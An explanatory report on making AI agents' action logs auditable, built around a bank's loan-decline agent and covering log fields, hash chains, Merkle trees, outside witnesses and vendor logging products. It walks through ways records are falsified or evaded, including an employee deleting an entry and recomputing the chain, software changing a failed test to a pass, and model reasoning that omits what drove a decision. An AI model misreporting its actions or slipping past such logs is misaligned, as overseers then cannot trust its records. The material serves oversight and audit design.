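If the log never captured a field that the rule depends on, nobody can decide from that log whether the agent complied. This is because deciding π requires every field in F to be among those recovered from S, and at least one is missing. The paper says this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable". But it means a vendor can't make up for a missing field by logging more events of the same kind.

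Suppose the bank adopts the rule that a decline needs prior human review, so the agent may only propose one. The agent sends a decline letter at 10:16. The verdict depends on what the log holds about the review:

| Approval information in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The log format has no approval field | Undecidable |
| A loan officer approved this decline at 10:12 | Complies |
| A loan officer approved this decline at 10:20 | Violates |
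| The field reads "no review" | Violates |
| The field is blank | Undecidable |

Without an approval field, reviewed and unreviewed declines leave identical entries, so an auditor can't treat a missing approval as a violation. A blank field is also ambiguous, because the officer may have skipped the review or the software may have failed to record it. The contract should therefore require an explicit value even when no review took place. It should also require the approval to identify the exact decline the officer saw. Otherwise, the agent could change the stated reason afterwards and the decline would still appear approved.

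The result applies to a particular record, so adding a second record can change the result. If the bank's own loan system logged the officer's review, the bank may be able to answer a question from both logs that it can't answer from the vendor's alone. Both logs must include the same application number so that the bank can match their entries.

The proposition is slightly too strict for rules with several parts. If a rule requires both an income check and a human review before a decline, a reliable record that the agent skipped the income check proves a violation, even if the bank knows nothing about the review. The bank can avoid the problem by splitting such rules into single conditions.

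A record with every field can still lead to a wrong verdict. The recorded approval could be false, or the officer could have clicked "approve" without reading anything. Many important rules aren't structural. The paper's example is a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer, which requires judgment about what the words reveal. Rules on fair treatment of applicants also require judgment.

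Even so, the bank can use the method before it signs the contract. It writes down its rules, lists the fields each one needs, and tries to decide from the vendor's sample record whether each rule was followed. If it can decide fourteen of twenty rules, the record scores 70%, and the bank can ask the vendor to add the fields missing for the other six.

### Evidence that such records are needed and feasible

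*Auditable Agents* supports its case with three studies, one each on inspecting an agent before deployment, controlling it while it runs, and reconstructing events afterwards. All three use tools that the paper's authors built.

For the first, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, for security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings, rated 269 of them critical, and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it. The paper argues that projects lacking basic security are unlikely to produce trustworthy audit records.

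That is indirect evidence about logging, because a tool that runs a dangerous command without checking it could still log the command accurately. The findings may also include many false positives. When a later version of Agent Audit scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and then automatically classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. Dai and colleagues' audit of sixteen agent frameworks is better evidence that agent logs fall short, because it examined the frameworks' records directly.

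The runtime study tested Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis scans the call's contents, applies the deployer's policies, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a vendor would struggle to argue that such checks make an agent too slow. The measured delays don't include the wait for a human reviewer, which would be the main delay under the bank's rule.

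Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers had selected the attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how Aegis would cope with an attacker trying to evade it. Aegis also can't record an action that reaches the outside world without going through it.

The third study examined what an investigator could recover without ordinary logs. It used implicit execution tracing, which subtly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Anyone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a shared text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent. It also recovered much of the order in which the agents contributed.

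In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution to whole agents scored only 22 to 24%, compared with 0 to 4% for other methods. If the score were the share of correct guesses, random guessing among four to six agents would score 17 to 25%. The other methods scored well below that, which suggests a stricter measure, but *Auditable Agents* doesn't explain the measure, so this result is hard to interpret.

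The method can help establish who wrote something, but according to the paper, it can't check policies or repair altered records. For the declined applicant, it might identify which agent wrote a sentence in her letter, but it couldn't establish whether anyone reviewed the decision. It would also work only if the vendor had installed it beforehand.

The paper hasn't yet shown a complete audit of one real system, and it examined no commercial products. Its most practical contribution is an "Auditability Card", which has one question for a vendor about each of the five properties and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The sample answer to the sixth question for Aegis is that Aegis has no built-in recovery and depends on external evidence. A bank could put the same six questions to any vendor.

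### Two log formats compared

A bank can base its fields on existing formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format specifically for agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI that many developers already use.

Sharif's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. It isn't an IETF standard, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. The format is meant to complement an identity protocol that Sharif also wrote. The draft's mapping to laws and standards is unreliable. It gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems, although the EU had already postponed them, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970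 as a standard on system life cycles when it covers logging. A vendor that advertises compliance with this draft is following one author's proposal, which may still contain good ideas.

OpenTelemetry's conventions have wider backing but are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agents that make them.

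| What the bank needs to know | Sharif's draft | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version acted | Required | Expected where available |
| Which tool the agent called | Required | Recommended |
| What the agent sent and received | Fingerprints required; raw content banned | Off by default |
| Whether authorisation came before the action | Required for high-risk uses | No field |
| Whether a person approved the action | Optional | No field |
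| Which policy applied | Optional | No field |
| Whether anyone changed the record later | Hash chain required; signature optional | No field |

By default, an agent that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions produces the sort of log that *Auditable Agents* warns about. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the log includes metadata such as model names, token counts and durations, but omits prompts and tool arguments unless someone turns them on. The loan agent's log would show that it called the income service but omit the response. This default is sensible for developers, who may not want customers' data in their debugging tools. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the conventions serve someone looking for bugs and leave out much of what an auditor needs, including approvals and permissions.

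Sharif's draft is closer to what the bank needs. It requires every entry to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk uses, it also requires one entry recording the authorisation of any action that changes an outside system, and normally another recording the outcome. The earlier entry matters because a log written entirely afterwards can't prove that a check came first.

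But a vendor could follow the draft format exactly and still not record whether a loan officer approved the decline, so the bank couldn't tell from the record whether its rule was followed. The draft's field for human intervention is optional, and its entry for passing a case to a person requires the reason and the recipient but not the person's decision.

The draft also recommends that a component separate from the agent, such as a gateway, write the log in most deployments where an outside authority has verified the agent's identity. This would help if the agent misreports its own actions, but not necessarily if the vendor is dishonest, since the vendor may run both the agent and the gateway.

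Most banks will probably find it simplest to accept OpenTelemetry's format, specify a fixed version in the contract, turn on the content fields and add any fields the format lacks. The added fields should include the application number, the policy version, the authorisation and the reviewer's decision.

### Full content or fingerprints

The two formats handle sensitive content differently. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and requires fingerprints of tool parameters and responses instead. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the data. If someone later produces the original, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches, but nobody can recover the original from the fingerprint if no copy was kept.

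In the loan case, a fingerprint of the income service's response would be useful if the service still had its copy. Even then, the two copies would have to match exactly, because a different date format or an extra space produces a different fingerprint. If the service had deleted its copy, the bank couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether the applicant's income was above the threshold. It therefore couldn't check compliance with the rule "decline only if income is below the threshold", even though the log had an entry for the response.

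Fingerprints also protect privacy less well than Sharif's draft suggests. The draft states that nobody can reverse a fingerprint to recover the original data, but an attacker can guess short, predictable data. If an entry held the fingerprint of a whole-euro income below €200,000, a laptop could try every possible figure in about a second. Adding a long random value to the data before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the attacker can't get that value.

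For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the log. Sharif's draft also allows separate storage for raw data. The bank could keep the full income response in storage that it controls and put both a reference and a fingerprint in the log. Ordinary staff could then read the log without seeing the applicant's finances, while an auditor with permission could open the response and check that nobody had altered it.

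Keeping full content costs more than keeping fingerprints alone, and it creates another store of personal data that someone could steal. The bank can limit the risk by keeping full content only where one of its rules requires it or where it is likely to be needed in a dispute. That clearly includes a response that determines whether someone gets a loan, but probably not a routine query about the bank's opening hours.

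### Erasing personal data

People in the EU can sometimes require an organisation to erase their personal data, though exceptions include records that the law requires it to keep. Deleting any entry would break a hash chain, so Sharif's draft replaces the deleted entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's identifier, time and place in the chain, the reason for deletion and a fingerprint of the original. Software that checks the chain can then accept the break.

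A dishonest vendor could also use a tombstone to hide evidence, by deleting an embarrassing entry and citing a privacy request. The chain would still pass the check. The bank should require its own approval for each tombstone and keep evidence of the privacy request behind it.

Separate storage makes erasure easier because the bank can delete the income response, and any random value used in its fingerprint, without changing the log entry or the chain. This works only if the log itself holds little personal data. A free-text field such as "declined because of irregular income after illness" would leave personal data in the log, so coded reasons are safer. *Auditable Agents* lists selective recording, redaction and restricted access as possible ways to reconcile detailed records with privacy law, but doesn't test whether they preserve enough evidence for an audit.

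### When one agent delegates to another

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several agents share a task. Suppose the loan agent passes the income check to a second agent, which uses another company's tool to query the income service. The log of the query might include only the second agent's name. The auditor would then know which agent sent the query but not who asked for it, what the instructions were or who chose the tool.

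*Auditable Agents* counts an action as fully attributed only if the record traces it from the component that carried it out back to the person or organisation that started the task. Aegis, the paper's own runtime tool, doesn't meet this standard because it records the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain. Sometimes there is no simple chain to record because the outputs of several agents jointly shaped the decision.

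Sharif's draft requires the delegating agent to log the identity of the agent receiving the task and a fingerprint of the instructions. If agents work in parallel, each keeps its own log, and the parent agent's log must point to the others. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) go further in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, proposing that audit information be passed along with the task so that records made by different systems connect the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action. Their proposal is also an Internet-Draft, so a bank can't assume that its suppliers support it.

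For now, the bank can require every agent and tool in the process to carry the loan application number and an identifier for the step that triggered the call. These will let an auditor find the related entries in each company's log, though they won't show why an agent delegated the task. The contract must also bind the vendor's subcontractors, or the trail may end at the first handover to another company.

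### Storing the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and under the guidance from the Singapore meeting, developers would log it. This reasoning can be very helpful to an investigator. If the loan agent wrote "income service unavailable, using an estimate", the investigator could find the error directly from that entry.

A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of why it made a decision. The model may leave out something that influenced it or give a plausible justification for a choice it had already made. The most capable models are also increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A log with no suspicious reasoning therefore shouldn't reassure an auditor much.

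Storing the reasoning also has drawbacks. It may contain speculation about an applicant's health or family that never affected the decision but would be damaging if it leaked. Vendors may object that it reveals how their product works. The bank and the vendor may also worry about how it would look in court, which gives them a reason to discard it even when it would help the applicant.

The draft formats differ on whether to keep the reasoning. Sharif's has an optional fingerprint of it, which could prove that a text produced later was the original but wouldn't oblige the vendor to keep that text. Birkholz's, another Internet-Draft, includes the reasoning itself in the record. If the bank wants reasoning for investigations, it needs the text and a note of whether that text is the model's original output or a summary.

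For the loan agent, it seems reasonable to keep the agent's text for declines and for cases passed to a loan officer, with tighter access than the rest of the log. The bank should treat this text as the agent's account of what happened and compare it with the tool responses. None of the bank's rules should depend on it. For example, the agent's statement that an officer approved a decline is a poor substitute for an approval entry from the system the officer used.

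## Making changes and gaps in the log detectable

Even if the contract lists every field the bank needs and the vendor's agent records them all, the vendor will have had six months to edit or remove entries by the time the applicant complains. The bank needs a way to find out whether it did. The usual techniques for detecting such changes are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces them from Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps to Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Few agent systems use these techniques; *Auditable Agents* found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

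### From a single fingerprint to a witness

The fingerprints in agent logs commonly come from SHA-256, a hash function that produces 32 bytes for an input of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry e_i stores the fingerprint of the entry before it:

e_i.prev = H(e_{i−1})

H is the hash function. The first entry stores zeros in place of a fingerprint because nothing precedes it. Each later entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so the fingerprint of the newest entry, called the head, depends on the whole log.

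To check one entry against the head, an auditor needs all the later entries as well, which is slow in a long log and could expose other applicants' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. For five entries with fingerprints h₁ to h₅, repeating the last one to fill the gaps, the steps are:

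a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), c = H(h₅ ‖ h₅)

M = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ c) )

The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the vendor supplies that entry and the three fingerprints h₄, a and H(c ‖ c). The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three fingerprints in order, and checks whether the answer is M. Under Microsoft's guidance for its own transparency service, the verifier recomputes the root this way and then checks the signature on it, because software that simply accepts a value from the service can miss an error. The proof grows by only about one fingerprint each time the log doubles in length. According to *Right to History* (2026), the proof for a log of 80 million events is about 3 kilobytes.

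The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* groups entries into batches called epochs, builds a tree for each, and chains the roots together:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), with R_0 = H(M_0 ‖ 0³²)

M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, R_t is its epoch root, and 0³² is 32 zero bytes. If somebody removes a whole epoch, the next epoch root no longer matches the one before it.

The vendor can also sign each root. A signature proves that someone with the vendor's key approved that version of the log, but the vendor can use the same key to sign a different version later. *Auditable Agents* ranks signed records highest on its integrity scale, so a vendor could get the top rating for a log that it can still rewrite.

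Preventing that requires a witness, a party outside the log keeper's control that stores fingerprints of the log. In one Internet-Draft hosted by the IETF, the witness checks that each new root is consistent with earlier ones, countersigns it, and publishes the countersignature where the log keeper can't change it.

### Three attacks on a five-entry log

Suppose the vendor's log of the applicant's case has these entries:

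| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:11:02 | Agent read the credit file |
| 2 | 10:11:05 | Agent asked the income service for her income |
| 3 | 10:11:35 | Income service timed out; agent used an estimate |
| 4 | 10:12:00 | Loan officer approved the decline |
| 5 | 10:16:00 | Agent sent the decline letter |

Entry 3 would probably make the vendor lose the dispute, so in the first attack an employee changes it to "income service returned a figure below the threshold" and changes nothing else. Entry 4 still holds the fingerprint of the original entry 3. When the bank computes a fingerprint from the edited text, it doesn't match the one in entry 4, so the bank can detect the edit without anyone's help.

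In the second attack, the employee deletes entry 3 and repairs the chain, so that the officer's approval stores the fingerprint of entry 2 and the letter stores the approval's new fingerprint. The remaining entries are numbered 1 to 4, and every link is correct. As *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out, the chain contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every link. The bank may wonder why the income service never answered, but the chain gives it no evidence of a deletion. The employee could hide the edit from the first attack in the same way.

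In the third attack, the employee makes the same deletion, but a witness had already stored the number of entries (five) and the head, H(e₅), at 10:17. The vendor's log now has four entries and a different head. Adding a filler entry would restore the count but not the head. The bank can therefore prove that the vendor changed the log, but it can't prove what the missing entry contained unless somebody kept a copy.

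| Attack | Do the links match? | Does the log match the witness? | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 edited, nothing else changed | No, entry 4 holds the old fingerprint | No witness needed | Yes |
| Entry 3 deleted, chain recomputed | Yes | No witness | No |
| The same deletion, witness holds the count and head | Yes | No, both differ | Yes |

The third result depends on when the witness last stored a fingerprint. If that had been at 10:11:10, that fingerprint would cover only entries 1 and 2, and the vendor could rewrite everything after them.

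Cutting off the end of a log is even easier than deleting from the middle, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens the work of genome-designing agents for biosecurity risks, acknowledges that the same administrator controls the system's log and the software that checks it, and could shorten or rewrite the log undetected. The software can compare the log with an entry count and chain head stored elsewhere, but the developers don't run a service that stores them.

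### What the Agent Flight Recorder tests found

*Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of these layers on agent logs. It assumes that an attacker takes over the computer running the agent and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different versions of the log to different people (a fork). The design can protect entries written before the takeover if the published roots stay available and unchanged, if the verifier's keys and any outside monitoring remain secure, or if an earlier copy of the log exists elsewhere. It does not guarantee that later entries are true.

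This fits a hacked vendor better than a dishonest one. A vendor that runs the recorder controls the computer from the first day, so even its earliest entries could be false. Publishing the roots would only stop it from changing the entries afterwards.

The researchers tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. They timed 10,000 simulated events in each of 30 runs, and tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a 10,000-event log.

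| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| + Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| + roots on a public blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

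There were no false alarms. The full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with the plain log. The paper gives the increase as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the totals for recording an event. Either time is negligible beside the 8.3 milliseconds that Aegis took to check a tool call. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed an epoch and the software had to prepare a blockchain transaction, which could be done in the background.

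The hash chain missed one in ten edits and one in ten deletions, all at the final entry, which has no later entry to hold its fingerprint. If the simulated attacker had recomputed the later links, as in the second attack on the loan log, the chain would have caught nothing. The same applies to the Merkle tree if the attacker can also replace the stored tree. Only the configuration with published roots caught the forks. Because each version in a fork is internally valid, this test comes closest to a careful rewrite, so the jump from 0% to 100% in the fork column is the most important result for the bank.

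The researchers also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A keyword search for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command returned 79 entries, and a search for the delegation behind the command returned 13. Only one entry was right in each case. Searching the structured fields returned only the right entry both times. The improvement comes from recording each fact in its own field, which a bank could do without cryptography. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, so an investigator facing an unfamiliar incident would probably do worse.

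The workloads were synthetic except for five real SWE-agent runs, with 38 events in total, which the researchers used only to check the overhead. They didn't test other ways of publishing the roots. Completeness is explicitly not a goal of the design, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log.

### The cost at a million events a month

A bank that processes many applications might generate a million events a month. At 512 bytes each, they would take up about half a gigabyte a month, or 12.8 gigabytes over the 25 months that Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications. With epochs of 100 events, the recorder would need roughly six minutes of computing time a month, mostly to prepare blockchain transactions. Full credit files and income responses, which the design keeps in separate encrypted storage, would take up much more space.

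The cost of publishing roots depends on the size of each epoch and the choice of blockchain. The paper's figure of $2.30 per 100,000 events assumes epochs of 100 events and a layer-2 network, a cheaper system built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. Scaled to a million events spread evenly over a 30-day month, the paper's prices give:

| Events per epoch | Roots published a month | Average time between roots | Layer-2 cost | Ethereum cost |
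|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 26 seconds | $229.50 | $688,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.3 minutes | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 43 minutes | $2.30 | $6,885 |

The researchers measured the computation each transaction needed on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices, so actual costs will vary. The time between roots matters because the vendor can rewrite any entries that no published root covers yet. At night, when few applications arrive, an epoch of 100 events might stay open for hours. The bank should therefore ask for a root after a fixed number of events or a fixed time, whichever comes first. Even frequent publication is cheap on a layer-2 network, so price is not a good reason to omit it.

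### Where to lodge the fingerprints

According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), timestamping services, transparency logs and restricted ledgers may offer similar properties to publishing on a blockchain, under different trust assumptions. If the operator runs the protected log itself, everyone still has to rely on the operator.

| Where the fingerprint goes | Whom the bank must trust | What can still go wrong |
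|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever administers the storage | The administrator may be the vendor, which could present a different store |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's signing key and clock | The vendor could timestamp two versions and produce the one it prefers |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, less so if outsiders compare copies | The operator could show different versions to different people |
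| Public blockchain | The network staying available and its history staying fixed | The vendor could publish late, or lose the entries behind the root |

A timestamp proves that a fingerprint existed by a certain time, but the timestamping authority normally returns the proof to the requester and keeps no public list. The bank should therefore collect each timestamp when the authority issues it. A transparency log makes it harder for the vendor to maintain a hidden second version of the record, because outsiders can check that no entries have been changed or removed.

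*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that a public blockchain is the only option it compares that the parties don't have to agree on in advance. The verifier still needs to know which blockchain address belongs to the vendor's recorder and must get the log entries from somewhere else. The paper says that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor.

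The bank and the vendor sign a contract anyway, so they can name a witness in it. A blockchain is more attractive when an agent deals with companies that have no contract with its operator. For the loan agent, an outside log that both parties agree on is probably enough, and much easier to explain to a court than a blockchain.

### Two proposals for an outside record keeper

The open-source package *halo-record* adds an entry to a hash chain for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. At intervals it can send a witness just the number of entries and the chain's head, so the witness never sees the applicant's data. The package records fingerprints and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments, so the bank would have to store the full income response elsewhere.

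Anyone can run a witness for the package. A witness run by the vendor may reassure the vendor, but the bank should not rely on it. If the bank runs the witness, it can detect changes by the vendor. The applicant has less reason to trust a witness run by the bank, because the bank and the vendor may both want to defend the decision to decline her. For her, the witness should be run by a party with no stake in that decision.

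Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that the package's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund it by selling a hosted witness service. Kuan argues that vendors will adopt such logs because they help close deals, but he says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying the package out. His business depends on buyers wanting outside witnesses, but the argument for having one holds whoever sells the service.

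Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, would give the outsider a larger role. SCITT stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, an IETF architecture in which a company signs statements and registers them with a transparency service, which returns a receipt. Emirdag applies it to agents. The organisation that runs the agent signs a record of each consequential action, including credit decisions, and an independent "Evidence Custodian" keeps the records in an append-only chain. The link between records also covers the time and the agent's identity:

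chain_hash = SHA-256(content_hash ‖ prev_chain_hash ‖ action_timestamp ‖ agent_id)

Anyone checking a record recomputes the fingerprint of its contents and the chain link, checks the signature, and confirms that the sequence number is one higher than the previous record's. The custodian must reject a record that arrives more than five minutes after its stated capture time. Since the sender supplies the capture time, the time when the custodian admitted the record is better evidence of when it existed.

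The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, which rules out both the bank and the vendor. Under the draft, the tamper-evidence guarantees are void if one organisation is both operator and custodian. If the two are separate but collude, they can invent, suppress or change records, and anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts would not detect it. A second witness would make this harder.

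The underlying architecture became a Proposed Standard in June 2026, but Emirdag's version for agents is an individual draft. The IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, includes an October revision of the draft among 39 related documents, several of which propose other formats for agent records. Emirdag also has a commercial interest. *Evidence Envelope Specification* (Emirdag, 2026) releases the record format under an open licence, but Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, keeps its custody infrastructure proprietary. A bank can separate the roles without adopting the draft or hiring VERIDIC.

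### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

Both proposals claim to detect more missing records than they can. The page for *halo-record* acknowledges that an operator could delete a bad day's records or never write a record, and presents the witness as the remedy for both. A witness can detect the deletion if it stored a fingerprint beforehand, but it can't detect that a record was never written. Emirdag suggests that a gap in the sequence numbers is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures the records. But if that software drops an action before numbering it, the next action gets that number and there is no gap.

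Zhao and colleagues prove that no improvement to the seal can solve this. Their proof compares two possible histories, like those in the earlier example of the 400 declines. In W₁ all 400 followed an income check. In W₂ there was also an unchecked decline, which the vendor left out. Let L(W) be the log that the vendor submits in each. Then:

1. L(W₁) = L(W₂), because the vendor submits the same 400 entries.
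2. The signatures, the hash chain and the witness's fingerprints all come from those entries, so they can be identical too.
3. A rule for judging the evidence has to give the same verdict in both cases, because it reads the same records.
4. If the verdict is that every decline followed a check, it is wrong in W₂. If the verdict is that some decline didn't, it is wrong in W₁.

A rule that never returns a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable". The proof holds regardless of how strong the hash function is or how many witnesses hold the fingerprints, but it assumes that the vendor could have omitted an action without changing any independent record the rule uses. The bank can remove that assumption by obtaining a record that the vendor doesn't write.

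Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues also warn in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, the SCITT standard, that a company can register some of its statements and withhold others. IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), another draft built on SCITT, covers a case very close to the loan agent's. If software reaches a data source without going through the gateway that issues receipts, the chain of receipts won't show it, and only the data source can supply the missing record. For the applicant's credit file, that source is the credit bureau.

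### Making omissions harder

A bank can also arrange its systems so that certain actions can't take effect by any path until their log entries are committed, which *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls completeness by construction. For example, the bank's letter system could send a decline only if the agent supplies a receipt from the outside log. Instructing the agent to log its own actions wouldn't achieve this, because a bug could let the letter go out without an entry.

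This works only for actions that must pass through the gate. It would stop an unlogged letter, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent had viewed a credit file without logging it. It also blocks all letters while the log is unavailable. That delay is tolerable for a loan decision but could be dangerous for an urgent hospital order.

*HANSARD* puts witnesses at five points that an agent must pass in order to act: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory writes, and delegation. Each witness numbers the events it observes, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This design avoids the weakness in Emirdag's draft because the witness assigns the numbers, but it still can't cover a channel that has no witness.

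### Testing a second record

Dai and colleagues tested how much a second record helps. They kept a ledger outside the harness, with one part logging all traffic between the harness and the model and another logging the processes and file changes on the computer. Software then compared the harness's record with the ledger. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record was an invention or alteration.

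The comparison caught all 28 falsified runs that the harness's own hash chain had passed. A stricter test used a third company's model and fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. In that test, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

In another test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the final tool output in a run never goes back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, only one false alarm remained. A bank will probably need to make similar adjustments before it can treat every mismatch as suspicious.

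The ledger also needs protection from whoever runs it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. If a bank's contracts let it obtain such copies, it can check the ledger against records that neither the bank nor the agent's vendor can rewrite. This check is less useful when the same company sells both the agent and the model.

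These were short coding tasks, and the researchers controlled the computer the agent ran on. A bank usually can't install a ledger inside a vendor's hosted platform. But it can log what reaches its own systems, such as requests for customer files and decline letters, and obtain matching records from the credit bureau and the income service. These records cover the actions most likely to matter in a dispute, but not the agent's exchanges with the model.

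### False entries that stay intact

A second record can also contain something false. Birkholz and colleagues make clear that registering a statement in the SCITT architecture proves only who issued it. If the loan agent records an invented income figure, a hash chain will preserve that figure, and a witness will help prove that nobody has changed it since.

Dai and colleagues tested a harder case, in which software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The ledger of model traffic contained the same false result, so comparing it with the harness's record revealed nothing. The other part of the ledger had logged the failure directly from the test process, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. For the loan agent, the equivalent is the income service's own log of what it returned. A copy that passed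 through the vendor's software is a weaker check, because the software could have changed the figure.

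## Buying and testing a vendor's logging product

A bank rarely designs a log from scratch. It buys an agent, or a platform for building one, and a log comes with it. The log's contents depend on the product, the subscription and often a setting that somebody has to turn on before the first application arrives. The vendor's documentation is a sensible place to start, but it describes what the log should contain, and the actual log may differ. In 2025 outsiders twice found that Microsoft's logs lacked events they should have contained.

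### What four vendors' products record

Microsoft logs the use of its Copilot assistants in Purview, its compliance product. According to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), logging is on by default for business customers. Microsoft's documentation lists the common fields, including the user, the time, the agent and its version, and the files or emails that the assistant read, created or changed. An entry contains an identifier for each prompt and response but not the text. None of the listed fields records a person's approval of an action.

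Purview can also log the use of other companies' AI applications. Customers have to turn this on and pay by the number of records, which Microsoft keeps for 180 days. Logging for Microsoft's own products, including agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, costs nothing extra.

OpenAI keeps separate logs for its business subscriptions and its developer platform. The subscription logs are available to organisations on the ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu plans, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. Elastic, whose search software imports these logs, lists eight types, which cover sign-ins, administrative changes, the text of conversations, requests to connected applications and the results, and the runs and connector calls of agents that a customer builds in ChatGPT. These logs contain much of what an auditor needs, but OpenAI keeps them for no more than 30 days.

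OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* explains that audit logs on the developer platform, where companies build their own software on OpenAI's models, cover only administrative events, such as new users and changed access keys. An owner has to turn the logs on. OpenAI keeps them on a "best-effort basis", guarantees no retention period, and tells customers who need them for compliance to store their own copies.

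Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its logs in much the same way. Its *Compliance API FAQ* describes a feed of who did what and when, which Anthropic keeps for six years. Enterprise customers can also retrieve chats, files and transcripts of agent sessions, including tool calls and their results. Companies that build their own software on Claude with an access key get administrative and resource events but no message text. If a customer turns the Compliance API off, the feed records this and then almost nothing else until somebody turns the API back on, and the missing activity can't be recovered.

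Anthropic documents what its transcripts leave out in more detail than most vendors do. They omit the model's reasoning, the agent's standing instructions, the definitions of its tools, and images. The transcripts cover sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent, that run on a user's own machine, but not sessions that run in the cloud or reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's platforms. Anthropic also cuts each tool input and result at 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more, and a long credit file could easily exceed that limit.

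Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes a feature that other vendors should copy. When a message has no content, a marker in the transcript gives the reason, such as an expired retention period or an interrupted response. Another marker flags replies that the customer's software supplied and that Anthropic couldn't match to its model's output. One weakness is that the reason "not captured" covers both content that Anthropic never stored and content that it is withholding, so a reader can't tell which applies.

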